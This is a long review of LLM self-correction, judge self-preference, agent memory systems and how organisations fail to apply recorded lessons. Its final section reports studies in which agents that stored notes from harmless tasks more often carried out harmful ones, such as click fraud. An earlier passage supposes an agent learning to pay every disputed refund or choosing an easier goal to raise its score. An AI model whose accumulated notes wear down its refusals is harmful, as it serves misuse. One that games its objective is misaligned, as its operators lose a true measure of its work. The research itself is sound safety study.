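*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 29 open-weight models and three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. One of the largest gains, from 17% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, looks doubtful because Yang and colleagues measured 71% for that model's predecessor on the same test. The low starting score may reflect how Zhang obtained or read the first answers.

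The measured rates show how differently revision can turn out:

| Model and task | Before | Right answers spoiled (a) | Wrong answers fixed (b) | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, school maths | 93.6% | 3% | 24% | 92.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, competition maths, untrained | 52.6% | 30% | 10% | 41.4% | Kumar and colleagues |
| The same model, trained to revise | 60.0% | 2% | 15% | 64.4% | Kumar and colleagues |
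| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school maths | 92.5% | 3% | 27% | 92.2% | Zhang |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 79.5% | 4% | 48% | 86.1% | Zhang |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% | Stav and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 35.4% | Stav and colleagues |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, still became slightly less accurate, though Zhang's limit on the length of its reasoning cut many solutions short. Gemini 2.5 Pro became slightly more accurate even though it changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones, because it started with so many wrong answers to correct.

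Kamoi and colleagues' conclusions have held up well. Reliable external feedback still helps, and training can make revision useful. Without either, models still correct themselves mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper, "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet", is now too sweeping. Trained models can correct some of their reasoning, and the best ones are at least less likely to make it worse. These studies all predate the strongest current models, which may do better.

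The problem may not disappear as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models fixed their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are harder to fix. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) warn that self-improvement loops become less effective once a model's ability to solve tasks outgrows its ability to judge the results.

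### A separate model as critic

A second model may contain information that the first one lacks, but several copies of one model add little. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems for two rounds. The debate used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a simple vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

When one model helps another, the result depends on which one is the helper. Reitich gave each of two models the other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and asked it to solve the same problems. Llama 3.2 fell from 84% to 67% with solutions by Mistral, the weaker model here, while Mistral rose from 35% to 85% with Llama's. Mistral's new score was only about one point higher than Llama's score alone, so a developer could have used Llama alone with nearly the same result. The helper in this experiment supplied a solution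 rather than a critique. Tao and colleagues had models revise each other's answers, and on the maths questions only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five, was broadly useful.

Another reason to use a separate critic is self-preference, a judge model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other judges give the same answer.

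Much of the apparent bias of LLM judges toward their own output disappears with careful controls. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' general uncertainty. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own output, nine favoured the other answer and three were close to neutral.

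Some bias towards a model's own output remains, and it can extend to related models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most judges overrated output from their own model or family relative to human ratings. *CAREBench* (2026) found judges modestly more lenient towards their own family's responses on child-safety risks. In the translation tests of *M-GATE* (2026), the bias appeared mainly in Google's judge and was negligible or not significant in those from Anthropic and OpenAI. But *M-GATE* compares judges with one another, so it can't detect a bias they all share.

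*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs even when they worked through a list of precise criteria, and that the bias was stronger for outputs they recognised as their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites an experiment in which labelling an answer as the judge's own changed its score. A developer should therefore hide from the critic who wrote an answer and, if possible, choose a critic from another model family. Neither step helps much if the critic is too weak to recognise the error. For the refund agent, a currency list would probably help more than any second model.

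### Right about the failure, wrong about the cause

An agent can notice that something went wrong and still explain it incorrectly. Huang and colleagues give an example from GPT-3.5. Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come, and each bag costs $2. The model subtracts the four absent friends and then multiplies the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives nine bags and $18. When told to look for problems, it arrives at the correct $24, but its explanation wrongly identifies the 0.75 bags per invited guest, a figure given in the problem, as the mistake.

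But the question included the 0.75. The actual mistake was allowing for the absent guests twice. The example counts as a successful correction because the final answer is right, and a test that scores only answers doesn't detect that the error was misdiagnosed.

The instruction can also suggest a false cause for the error. Kumar and colleagues told their model that there might be an error "because of lack of understanding of the question". In one of their examples, the model had understood the question but got the remainder wrong when dividing 192 by 7. It corrected the remainder despite the false explanation. If someone had then asked the model what went wrong, it could have repeated that explanation.

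Such mistakes happen for two general reasons. First, a wrong answer usually has several possible causes, and feedback that only marks the answer wrong doesn't distinguish between them. Second, the model writes its explanation afterwards as new text, which may sound plausible without matching the process that produced the error. Even correct answers often come with faulty reasoning. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), about 34% of the solutions with a correct final answer failed at least one check of their steps.

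Detecting an error may not be enough to correct it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found that flagging errors without supplying the correct reference value could leave accuracy unchanged. A model that never learned an obscure compound's identity will probably give another wrong answer.

A wrong explanation does more damage when the agent stores it for later tasks. After the complaint about the ¥50 refund, the agent might conclude that the refund tool drops the last two digits of four-digit amounts. It would then take special care with large refunds and still send ¥8 to a customer who paid ¥800. An engineer can test the explanation by entering 5000 directly into the tool in test mode. If the tool pays out ¥5,000, it isn't causing the error. The engineer can then test the real cause by removing the division by 100 and rerunning both orders, including the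 ¥800 one that wasn't part of the complaint.

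## How agents write, store and reuse lessons

Once the engineer knows why yen refunds went wrong, the lesson still has to reach the agent when it handles the next yen refund. Most systems that do this without changing the weights follow the same steps, but they differ in what the agent writes down, when it writes, and what happens to its older notes.

### From run log to new prompt

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, express the reuse of notes in one line:

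y = π([x; M(x)])

The new task is x, such as a request to refund an order. M is the memory store, and M(x) is the set of notes the agent retrieves from it for this task. The square brackets mean that a program joins the task and the notes into a single text. π is the model and y is its output. An agent without notes would produce π(x). Since the weights of π never change, any improvement has to come from the retrieved notes.

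The yen lesson goes through five steps:

1. The agent pays out ¥50, and the log records the whole run. The customer's complaint then supplies the feedback.
2. A model reads the log and the complaint and condenses them into a short note.
3. A program saves the note together with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. Texts on similar subjects have similar lists.
4. When a new request comes in, the program computes its embedding too and picks the notes whose lists are closest. Agents in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues retrieved three notes at a time.
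5. The program adds these notes to the prompt, and the model starts work.

A correct note can still fail at step 4. A request such as "refund order 5120" doesn't mention yen, and the agent sees the currency only after it opens the payment record, so the search may return notes about damaged parcels instead. The shop could file the note under "before any refund", or have the agent search again once it has the record. It could also load the note into every session, though it can't do that with hundreds of notes. Retrieving more notes isn't always better, since Zhao and colleagues found that notes from harmless tasks made agents more likely to carry out harmful ones.

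### What to write down, and when

Four well-known designs make these choices differently:

| Design | What the agent writes | When it writes | What happens to old notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion (2023) | A comment on what went wrong | After a failed attempt | They serve the retry and don't build up across tasks |
| Agent Workflow Memory | The steps of a routine that worked | After successful runs only | They stay fixed during use in the version Zhao and colleagues tested |
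| ReasoningBank (2025) | A lesson with a title and a one-sentence description | After every task | They all stay, and new ones join them |
| ACE (2025) | Short separate items, each with a record of how useful it was | After every task | A program updates single items and removes near-duplicates |

Reflexion is now mainly of historical interest. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises it and similar methods for writing text for use in a single interaction, so the agent accumulates no long-term knowledge. Reflexion's scores on retried tasks are therefore not comparable with the results of the other three designs, whose notes have to help on new tasks.

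Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores routines. A refund routine might be to open the order, read the payment record, enter the amount and confirm. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) argues that such routines are too specific and that agents should also learn from failures. In its system, a judge model first labels each run a success or a failure, without access to the correct result. The agent then extracts several lessons from the run, with different instructions for successes and failures.

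They compared the two designs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | No notes | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

AWM clearly helped one model, made almost no difference to the second and slightly hurt the third. These results come from the developers of a rival system, who had less reason to get the best out of AWM. ReasoningBank helped all three models and reduced the number of steps per task by about one. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported bugs in real software, ReasoningBank raised the share of bugs fixed from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

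Ouyang and colleagues also conclude that their notes transfer better between websites, but the WebArena evidence for this is thin. Only 29 tasks involved several sites, and on those tasks ReasoningBank's average lead of 4.6 points over the best alternative amounts to one or two tasks per model.

Including failures helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 46.5% of the shopping tasks with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both. AWM fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers added failed runs. This makes sense because the steps of a failed run are a poor routine to copy, but an agent can still learn from a lesson about which step to avoid.

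The judge model was right about only 72.7% of the shopping runs, but the results hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. This may be because much of what an agent learns on a website, such as where to find a customer's past orders, is true whether or not the run succeeded.

More attempts also produced better notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score across WebArena rose from 48.8% to 51.8% when the agent tried each task five times and compared the attempts before writing its notes. Extra attempts helped more when the agent had notes. On the shopping tasks, choosing the best of five attempts raised the score from 39.0% to 42.2% without notes and from 49.7% to 55.1% with them.

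### How rewriting erases detail

A store that only grows eventually becomes too long to use, so many systems have a model rewrite it. The model receives all the old notes and the new lesson, and writes a replacement. The next rewrite starts from that replacement, so anything left out is lost. The yen note might become "check the currency before refunding" and later "handle payments carefully", which is good advice but wouldn't have prevented the ¥50 refund.

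Small losses add up over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability q, the detail survives n rewrites with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.99, about 55% of details survive 60 rewrites.

An agent can also lose its stored lessons suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrote its whole store of notes after each task. After 60 tasks the store held 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without notes. The paper calls this context collapse. It documents only one case, so it does not show how often collapse happens.

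They also describe a related tendency towards short, general text. In one experiment they cite, systems that repeatedly improved their own instructions for writing software tests kept arriving at versions of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Such an instruction doesn't help an agent, because it would have done that anyway.

ACE, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, avoids full rewrites. It gives one model three jobs:

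1. As the Generator, it attempts the task and marks which existing notes helped or misled it.
2. As the Reflector, it examines the attempt and extracts lessons from what worked and what didn't.
3. As the Curator, it turns these lessons into a few short items.

An ordinary program then merges the items into the store. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped and how often it did harm. The program appends new items, updates old ones in place, and uses embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates. No model rewrites the whole store, so a bad update to the yen note can't delete the note about Ugandan shillings.

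Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, and on two financial tests. FiNER asks for the right label, out of 139, for items in company filings, and Formula asks for calculations. The agent either learned from separate training tasks beforehand or kept learning during the test. The scores are percentages, and for AppWorld they average four measures of task completion:

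| Test and time of learning | No notes | ACE with correct answers as feedback | ACE without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, beforehand | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| AppWorld, during the test | 42.4 | not reported | 56.1 |
| FiNER, beforehand | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| FiNER, during the test | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
| Formula, beforehand | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Formula, during the test | 67.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |

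The AppWorld gains are large, and the agent barely needed the correct answers. Code either runs or produces an error message, so the agent gets external feedback without them. On FiNER, where a wrong label produces no error message, ACE without the answers gained almost nothing when it learned beforehand and lost 3.4 points when it learned during the test. Some of that loss may be chance, since Formula scores differed by two points in the unexpected direction. But Dynamic Cheatsheet's scores fell on both financial tests under the same conditions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading feedback can pollute the notes.

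ACE beat Dynamic Cheatsheet by 4.2 points on AppWorld when both learned during the test and ACE started with an empty store. The headline lead of 7.6 points reported by Zhang and colleagues comes from a run in which ACE already had notes from the training tasks. ACE has a clearer advantage in cost. It cost $2.90 to run on FiNER, compared with $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, because short additions take far less text than repeated rewrites.

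Long notes aren't always necessary. Zhang and colleagues accept that a number puzzle with a fixed strategy may need only one rule. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) presents a system that also learns how to manage its notes, which ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The system reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks and was 13.6 times as fast. The paper also reports better performance with less text.

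Keeping every note causes problems when the facts change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added notes scored 0.21 after such a change, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. If the refund tool's next version handled the conversion itself, an old note about dividing dollar amounts by 100 would cause errors until it was removed.

### Dreaming

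In May 2026 Anthropic launched a feature called "dreaming" for this kind of maintenance. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a scheduled job that reviews an agent's past sessions and memory store, looks for patterns and reorganises the notes. It can combine experience from several agents to find mistakes that look like one-offs in any single session. For example, if ten copies of the refund agent each receive one complaint about yen, a job that reads all ten logs can connect them.

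The name is an analogy with human sleep, in which the brain replays recent experiences and turns some of them into lasting memories. The delay also has a practical purpose. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. A job that runs later can base that decision on which notes the agent actually needed.

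Dreaming still rewrites notes, so it could erase details as Dynamic Cheatsheet can. But the model works from the original session transcripts as well as the notes, so it can recover a detail that an earlier summary dropped. The job also writes a new store and never modifies the old one, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Dreams*. Developers can let changes take effect automatically or review them first.

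According to the launch announcement, Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, found that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in its own tests. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 5% to 30% or from 15% to 90%.

### Anthropic's memory experiments

Anthropic published more detailed tests in November 2026. In one, Claude models query a database to answer a series of questions. Each question starts a new session, and after answering, the model learns the correct answer and can leave notes for later sessions. Park's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored an average of 0.655 without notes and 0.838 with them, while Opus 5 rose from 0.564 to about 0.82. Because the model always received the correct answer, these gains are an estimate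 of what notes can do with very good feedback.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) that the models used their notes quite differently. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses and often didn't read them. Telling it to read the notes first and then test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Opus 5 didn't need this instruction, and most of its entries contained a rule, how it knew the rule was right, and warnings about problems it had met.

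When Anthropic told Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to record only failures, both models lost most of the benefit of having notes, probably because the rule made them discard confirmed answers and methods that worked, which could have helped with later questions. Ouyang and colleagues also got their best results from recording successes and failures together, and the soldiers in Ellis and Davidi's study improved more when they reviewed both.

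The most quoted comparison comes from the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which players collect badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. It had kept a file for every battle, item and character, and many were soon out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. Claude Fable 5 had earned four badges and kept nine files in two folders, plus one overview file. It recorded plans and tested strategies but left out facts that the screen always showed, such as the player's money.

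This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of note-taking, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have gone further with any notes. A controlled test would give one model both sets of habits. The 17 wasted steps are better evidence that keeping too many notes hurts performance.

A small store can also be inaccurate. After seven failed attempts to catch an easy Pokémon, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded on the next attempt and recorded the change as a rule. But catching a Pokémon depends partly on luck, and that attempt might have worked without the change. This is the same problem as the refund agent blaming the refund tool, except that here a success seems to confirm the explanation.

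Dreaming did correct one clear error. Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east and was using a building on the western side as a landmark. It wrongly noted that the building was on the eastern side and concluded that it had already crossed. It then fell down a one-way slope back to the earlier route three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic ran dreaming on the same folder of notes, and the model compared them with the session transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city. Both runs started from the same notes, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, but it is still a single case. The correction also depended on the transcript containing the correct information, which the log of the yen refund did not.

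Anthropic also used dreaming to build a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal files of a software company it had bought. Opus 5 agents worked on it for 128 sessions. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the files and graded the answers against criteria. Both 机器之心 and Park report that the answers met 61% of the criteria with the wiki and a search tool, and 53% with search alone. With the wiki alone, they met 48% at best.

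The eight-point gain is promising, but with only 25 questions, a few lucky answers could account for much of it. The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, or about half a million across all 25. The 128 sessions probably used far more than that, so such a wiki reduces total token use only if people ask many more questions.

Results on other documents suggest that a wiki is useful when answers draw on several files. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several files, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another task, where a search of a single file usually found the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third case, the wiki grew to 203 kilobytes, nearly twice the size of the ten documents it was supposed to organise.

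One failure closely resembled context collapse. Several agents summarised contract terms in a shared wiki table and overwrote each other's entries, and a legal brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude analyse the failure and revise the instructions. Each contract then got its own page, written by one agent that quoted the terms word for word, and coverage improved. ACE protects details in much the same way by keeping items separate.

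### When notes bring no gain

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Hu's (2026) master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*. Hu tested agents that meet each task only once, as a refund agent does when a payment can't be taken back. On Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark that is harder and more varied than AppWorld, agents with ACE did not consistently outperform agents that didn't learn.

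Hu points out that AppWorld suits ACE because its tasks are related and often use the same apps. A lesson about one email task is likely to apply to the next. The gains on AppWorld therefore apply only to work that repeats. An agent that handles refunds all day is well placed to benefit, but a general office assistant may not be.

Hu added another layer of learning to ACE by giving the part that writes the notes a memory of its own. Neither of the two versions Hu built reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld. With a smaller model, one of them produced much longer notes and performed worse.

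The Toolathlon experiment couldn't show why the notes failed to help, so Hu used an automated procedure to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed. The procedure examined the benchmark's internal files and the logs of agents' runs, and found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks. In 35 of them, it also found evidence that the agent had made a mistake. Hu chose tasks with many failures, where defects are most likely to turn up, so these figures don't show how many of Toolathlon's tasks are defective.

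The other 39 tasks are more worrying for an agent that learns from its scores. The audit found no supported mistake by the agent in those tasks, so a note explaining what the agent did wrong would probably be false. The same could happen at the shop. If the expected refund in a test is ¥50 but the correct refund is ¥5,000, an agent that pays the correct amount will fail the test and may conclude that it should start dividing yen by 100 again.

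## Why organisations fail to apply the lessons they record

A correct note has no effect unless someone acts on it. Companies and public agencies recorded lessons from their failures long before AI agents did, and researchers and auditors have studied what became of those lessons. Usually, the obstacle is that people can't find the lesson when they need it, nobody is responsible for acting on it, or nobody checks whether the fix worked.

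### Lessons as routines

Employees forget things and eventually leave, so an organisation needs another way to keep what it has learned. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organisations as turning their conclusions about the past into routines, such as rules, procedures and habits of work. If the shop in the refund example adds "check the currency" to its clerks' checklist, a clerk who joins next year will check it without hearing about the customer who got ¥50. If the lesson appears only in a report on the incident, the new clerk will probably never see it.

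A routine can fail because the conclusion behind it is wrong. In superstitious learning, people are convinced they have learned from experience, but they have credited the wrong cause. Argyris and Schön, two theorists of organisational learning, give the example of managers who attribute a rise in profits to their new policy when the market has improved. They also cite March's suggestion that managers like such conclusions because they seem to confirm that managers are in control.

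Outcomes can improve after a formal review without the review having caused the improvement. After an outbreak of plague in Madagascar in 2017, a review identified 23 priority improvements, and a year later the number of cases had fallen by about 90%. Stoto, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security*, take this as a sign that the improvements made an important difference. They may have, but governments tend to hold reviews after unusually bad outbreaks, and cases usually fall after those anyway.

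The other danger that Levitt and March describe is the competency trap. An organisation gets decent results from an inferior method, so it keeps using that method and never practises a better one enough to benefit from it. Suppose the shop's clerks can check a refund by hand in four minutes. A new program would take them seven minutes at first but only two after a month. A manager who compares the methods in the first week will keep the manual check, and the clerks will get even faster at it. Unlike superstitious learning, the trap doesn't require anyone to get the facts wrong, because the manual check really is faster that week. March also notes in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that growing skill with existing procedures makes experiments with others less attractive.

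### Correcting actions and questioning goals

Argyris and Schön also distinguish single-loop learning, in which people correct an action without changing the goals and assumptions behind it, from double-loop learning, in which they question those goals and assumptions too. A thermostat can turn on the heating whenever a room falls below 20 degrees, but a person has to ask whether 20 degrees is the right setting. At the shop, adding a currency check is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would involve asking why the shop counts a refund as successful as soon as the payment system accepts it.

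Argyris (1977), in *Double loop learning in organizations*, argues that double-loop learning requires people to challenge assumptions, norms and objectives openly. This is harder to delegate to the people under review. A manager can ask a team why it missed its target and expect a useful answer, but if the manager asks whether the target is right, the team has an interest in an easier one. A team that has done well under the current assumptions has an interest in keeping them, because questioning them casts doubt on its past decisions. *What is Double-Loop Learning?*, an article on leadership education, says that managers may welcome techniques that support their current practice but often become defensive about its underlying assumptions.

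Even an honest team may lack the evidence, because people mostly record what their targets measure. If the shop logs only whether each payment went through, its refund team can't tell how many customers received the wrong amount. The team may also have no authority to change the target.

### NASA's database of lessons

NASA has kept an online database of lessons from its projects since the mid-1990s. NASA learned from losing the Mars Observer, a 1992 mission, that a spacecraft should transmit data about its condition during critical manoeuvres. Engineers nevertheless designed the Mars Polar Lander without the ability to do this during descent, and NASA lost it during its landing attempt in December 1999. Investigators concluded that its engines had probably shut down too early because of a false signal that it had landed. Transmitting data wouldn't have prevented the crash, but it might have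 let them establish the cause for certain.

GAO's audit *NASA* (2002) surveyed all 192 of the agency's programme and project managers, and 115 replied. Of these, 58% said that NASA's systems didn't let them retrieve the right lessons at the right time, and 27% hadn't known that the agency's lessons database existed. It held more than 900 lessons, which one project official said took about two weeks to review. NASA checked lessons before adding them but never checked later whether they still applied. It counted searches but not how often projects used the lessons they found. Some managers were also reluctant to report mistakes that might hurt their careers.

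NASA agreed with the recommendations and improved the search function. Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the database, twelve had contributed to it and only six called it useful. One manager had found nothing helpful in it but said, "we were able to say that we had checked this box".

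Many NASA managers thought their projects were too unusual for other people's lessons to apply. Until 2007 NASA required managers to submit lessons throughout a project. After that it required them only at the end, when the people who made the early decisions might have moved on. Six of NASA's ten centres didn't link lessons to their engineering standards. This may be the most serious failure, because engineers have to follow standards even if they never open the lessons database.

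NASA's managers told GAO that they learned mainly from project reviews and conversations with colleagues, so the audits don't show that staff learned nothing. Neither audit compared the success of projects that did and didn't use the database. NASA's chief engineer said the database was worth its annual cost of about $750,000.

### Lessons in software teams

For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre. They expected to find good practice there because software errors can end a mission. All ten engineers said that the same kinds of failure kept recurring and that they had no formal process for reflecting on them. Half said that the team didn't write its lessons down. The lessons that were recorded were scattered across issue trackers, meeting notes and a wiki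 that few people used.

In practice, engineers asked their most senior colleague. That colleague remembered a project manager calling in tears because a satellite wouldn't start. The cause was a fault the team had fixed three months earlier. Relying on one person's memory is risky in this department, where another engineer said someone leaves every six months. But one recurring problem did stop after the team wrote a guideline, because new colleagues followed it as a routine.

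This is a small study of one department, and two of the ten interviewees co-wrote it, though they didn't analyse the interviews. Five earlier interviews in other industries, including defence and healthcare, produced similar findings. One engineer described several investigations that had found the same root cause, but nobody ever prioritised fixing it.

*Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024), a preliminary study, draws on 13 incident reports from companies such as GitHub and Slack and on interviews with seven engineers and managers. The reports listed 50 lessons and gave a planned action for only 29, though the companies may have recorded other actions elsewhere. One interviewee thought a report worth reading appeared perhaps every two or three weeks, but had no time to look through all the reports for it. Another had seen changes based on lessons cause new incidents.

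Sillito and Pope also describe a team that recorded the lesson "configuration is code" after a configuration change caused a failure affecting millions of users. The engineers couldn't agree on what the lesson meant in practice. They had fixed the specific faults, but configuration changes kept causing incidents. They therefore designed a tool to make such changes safer, but five years later nobody had started building it.

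One manager in the study, whose organisation had reviewed a series of bad software releases one at a time, had her engineers read all the reports and list how their test environment differed from the live system. This went further than the individual reviews because the engineers were questioning the assumption that the tests represented real use, which is close to double-loop learning.

Pope and Sillito (2026) followed lessons on a much larger scale at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, whose engineers work largely in public. They collected 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024 and found 1,362 proposed actions. About 30% of these had no link to a task or a code change, so the records don't show whether anyone carried them out. Pope and Sillito compared the 810 tasks that did have links with 492 randomly chosen tasks from the same period:

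| | Tasks following an incident | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| High or highest priority at the start | 32% | 12% |
| Completed | 72.6% | 61.6% |
| Abandoned | 10.9% | 19.9% |
| Still open | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Median time to close | 68 days | 29 days |
| Time to close, slowest quarter | at least 447 days | at least 133 days |

The completion rate is encouraging, although much of the gap exists because engineers closed more of the other tasks as duplicates or invalid. The delays are harder to explain, since these tasks had higher priorities. Some of the work is difficult. Engineers discussed these tasks more and often had to keep investigating the incident before they could decide what to change. But Pope and Sillito also looked closely at 33 tasks, most of them unusually slow or repeatedly reprioritised, and found that people had forgotten several, in some cases because it wasn't clear who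 owned them.

Wikimedia's figures suggest that once a lesson becomes a task in a tracker, people usually finish the work, though slowly. But engineers may create tasks mainly for the lessons they already intend to act on. Pope and Sillito also followed each change only until it entered the code repository. They didn't check whether it reached the live system or prevented another incident, so even a completed task is weak evidence that the organisation solved the problem.

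### What automatic retrieval changes for agents

An agent with a memory store avoids much of the trouble that NASA's managers had. A program can search the notes before every task, however busy the staff are, and the notes remain when an engineer leaves. GAO distinguished systems that "push" lessons to people from systems where people have to "pull" them. Automatic retrieval is a thorough form of push, though the search can still miss the relevant note.

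Retrieving a note doesn't make anyone responsible for fixing the underlying problem. An agent that retrieves the yen note refunds the right amount, but the shop still has no automatic test for yen refunds, and a second agent without the note will make the same mistake. The note could also delay a proper fix, because the complaints that would have prompted one will stop. This is speculative, but an engineer at the space centre described something similar, where the team solved each case separately and then met the same problem again elsewhere.

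The lack of checks is more dangerous with agents. A wrong lesson does little harm in a database that nobody opens, but an agent that reads its notes before every refund may apply a wrong lesson hundreds of times before anyone notices. Superstitious learning should be easier to detect in agents, though. The shop can run the same test refunds with and without a note and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun Madagascar's plague season without the 23 improvements.

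Automatic retrieval may also deepen a competency trap. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Wang (2026) simulated organisations of people and AI agents choosing between workflows. While the best workflow stayed the same, keeping all past evidence raised the net value per task from 0.452 to 0.480 under one decision rule. When the ranking of workflows reversed, the old evidence delayed the switch to the better one. A simulation can't show how often this happens in practice, but an agent with forty notes on the old refund tool and none on its replacement would be in a similar position. Wang recommends recording where each piece of evidence applies and when it expires, which NASA didn't do for its lessons.

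Double-loop learning, which includes questioning the goal itself, remains difficult for agents. An agent may not be defensive in the way that managers are, but it normally takes its goal from its instructions. If a shop tells its refund agent to reduce complaints, the agent may learn to pay every disputed amount. Letting the agent revise the goal would create a new problem, because it could improve its score by choosing an easier goal. Its log also contains only what the shop decided to record. Someone else therefore has to decide what counts as a good refund, and to reconsider that decision using evidence from outside the log, such as calls to a sample of customers who never complained.

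## How accumulated notes can make an agent less safe

A wrong note makes the agent repeat a mistake, but correct notes can do harm too. Suppose the refund agent has stored a hundred accurate lessons about completing refunds quickly, and someone then asks it to send a refund to a stolen card. The model might well have refused without the notes. Several research groups have tested this effect, and most found that agents with notes refuse less often.

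### Harmless notes and harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues let agents collect notes only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test tasks that an agent carries out. The term is a little misleading here because nobody tampered with the notes.

For the web tests, the agents drew up routines from 812 WebArena tasks, using the AWM design. They then faced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks in categories such as click fraud and fake identities, and 657 web cases from a second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench. For the household tests, agents in a simulated home learned from 269 ordinary chores in SafeAgentBench and then received 269 dangerous instructions. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, before and after the agents had notes:

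| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
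| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

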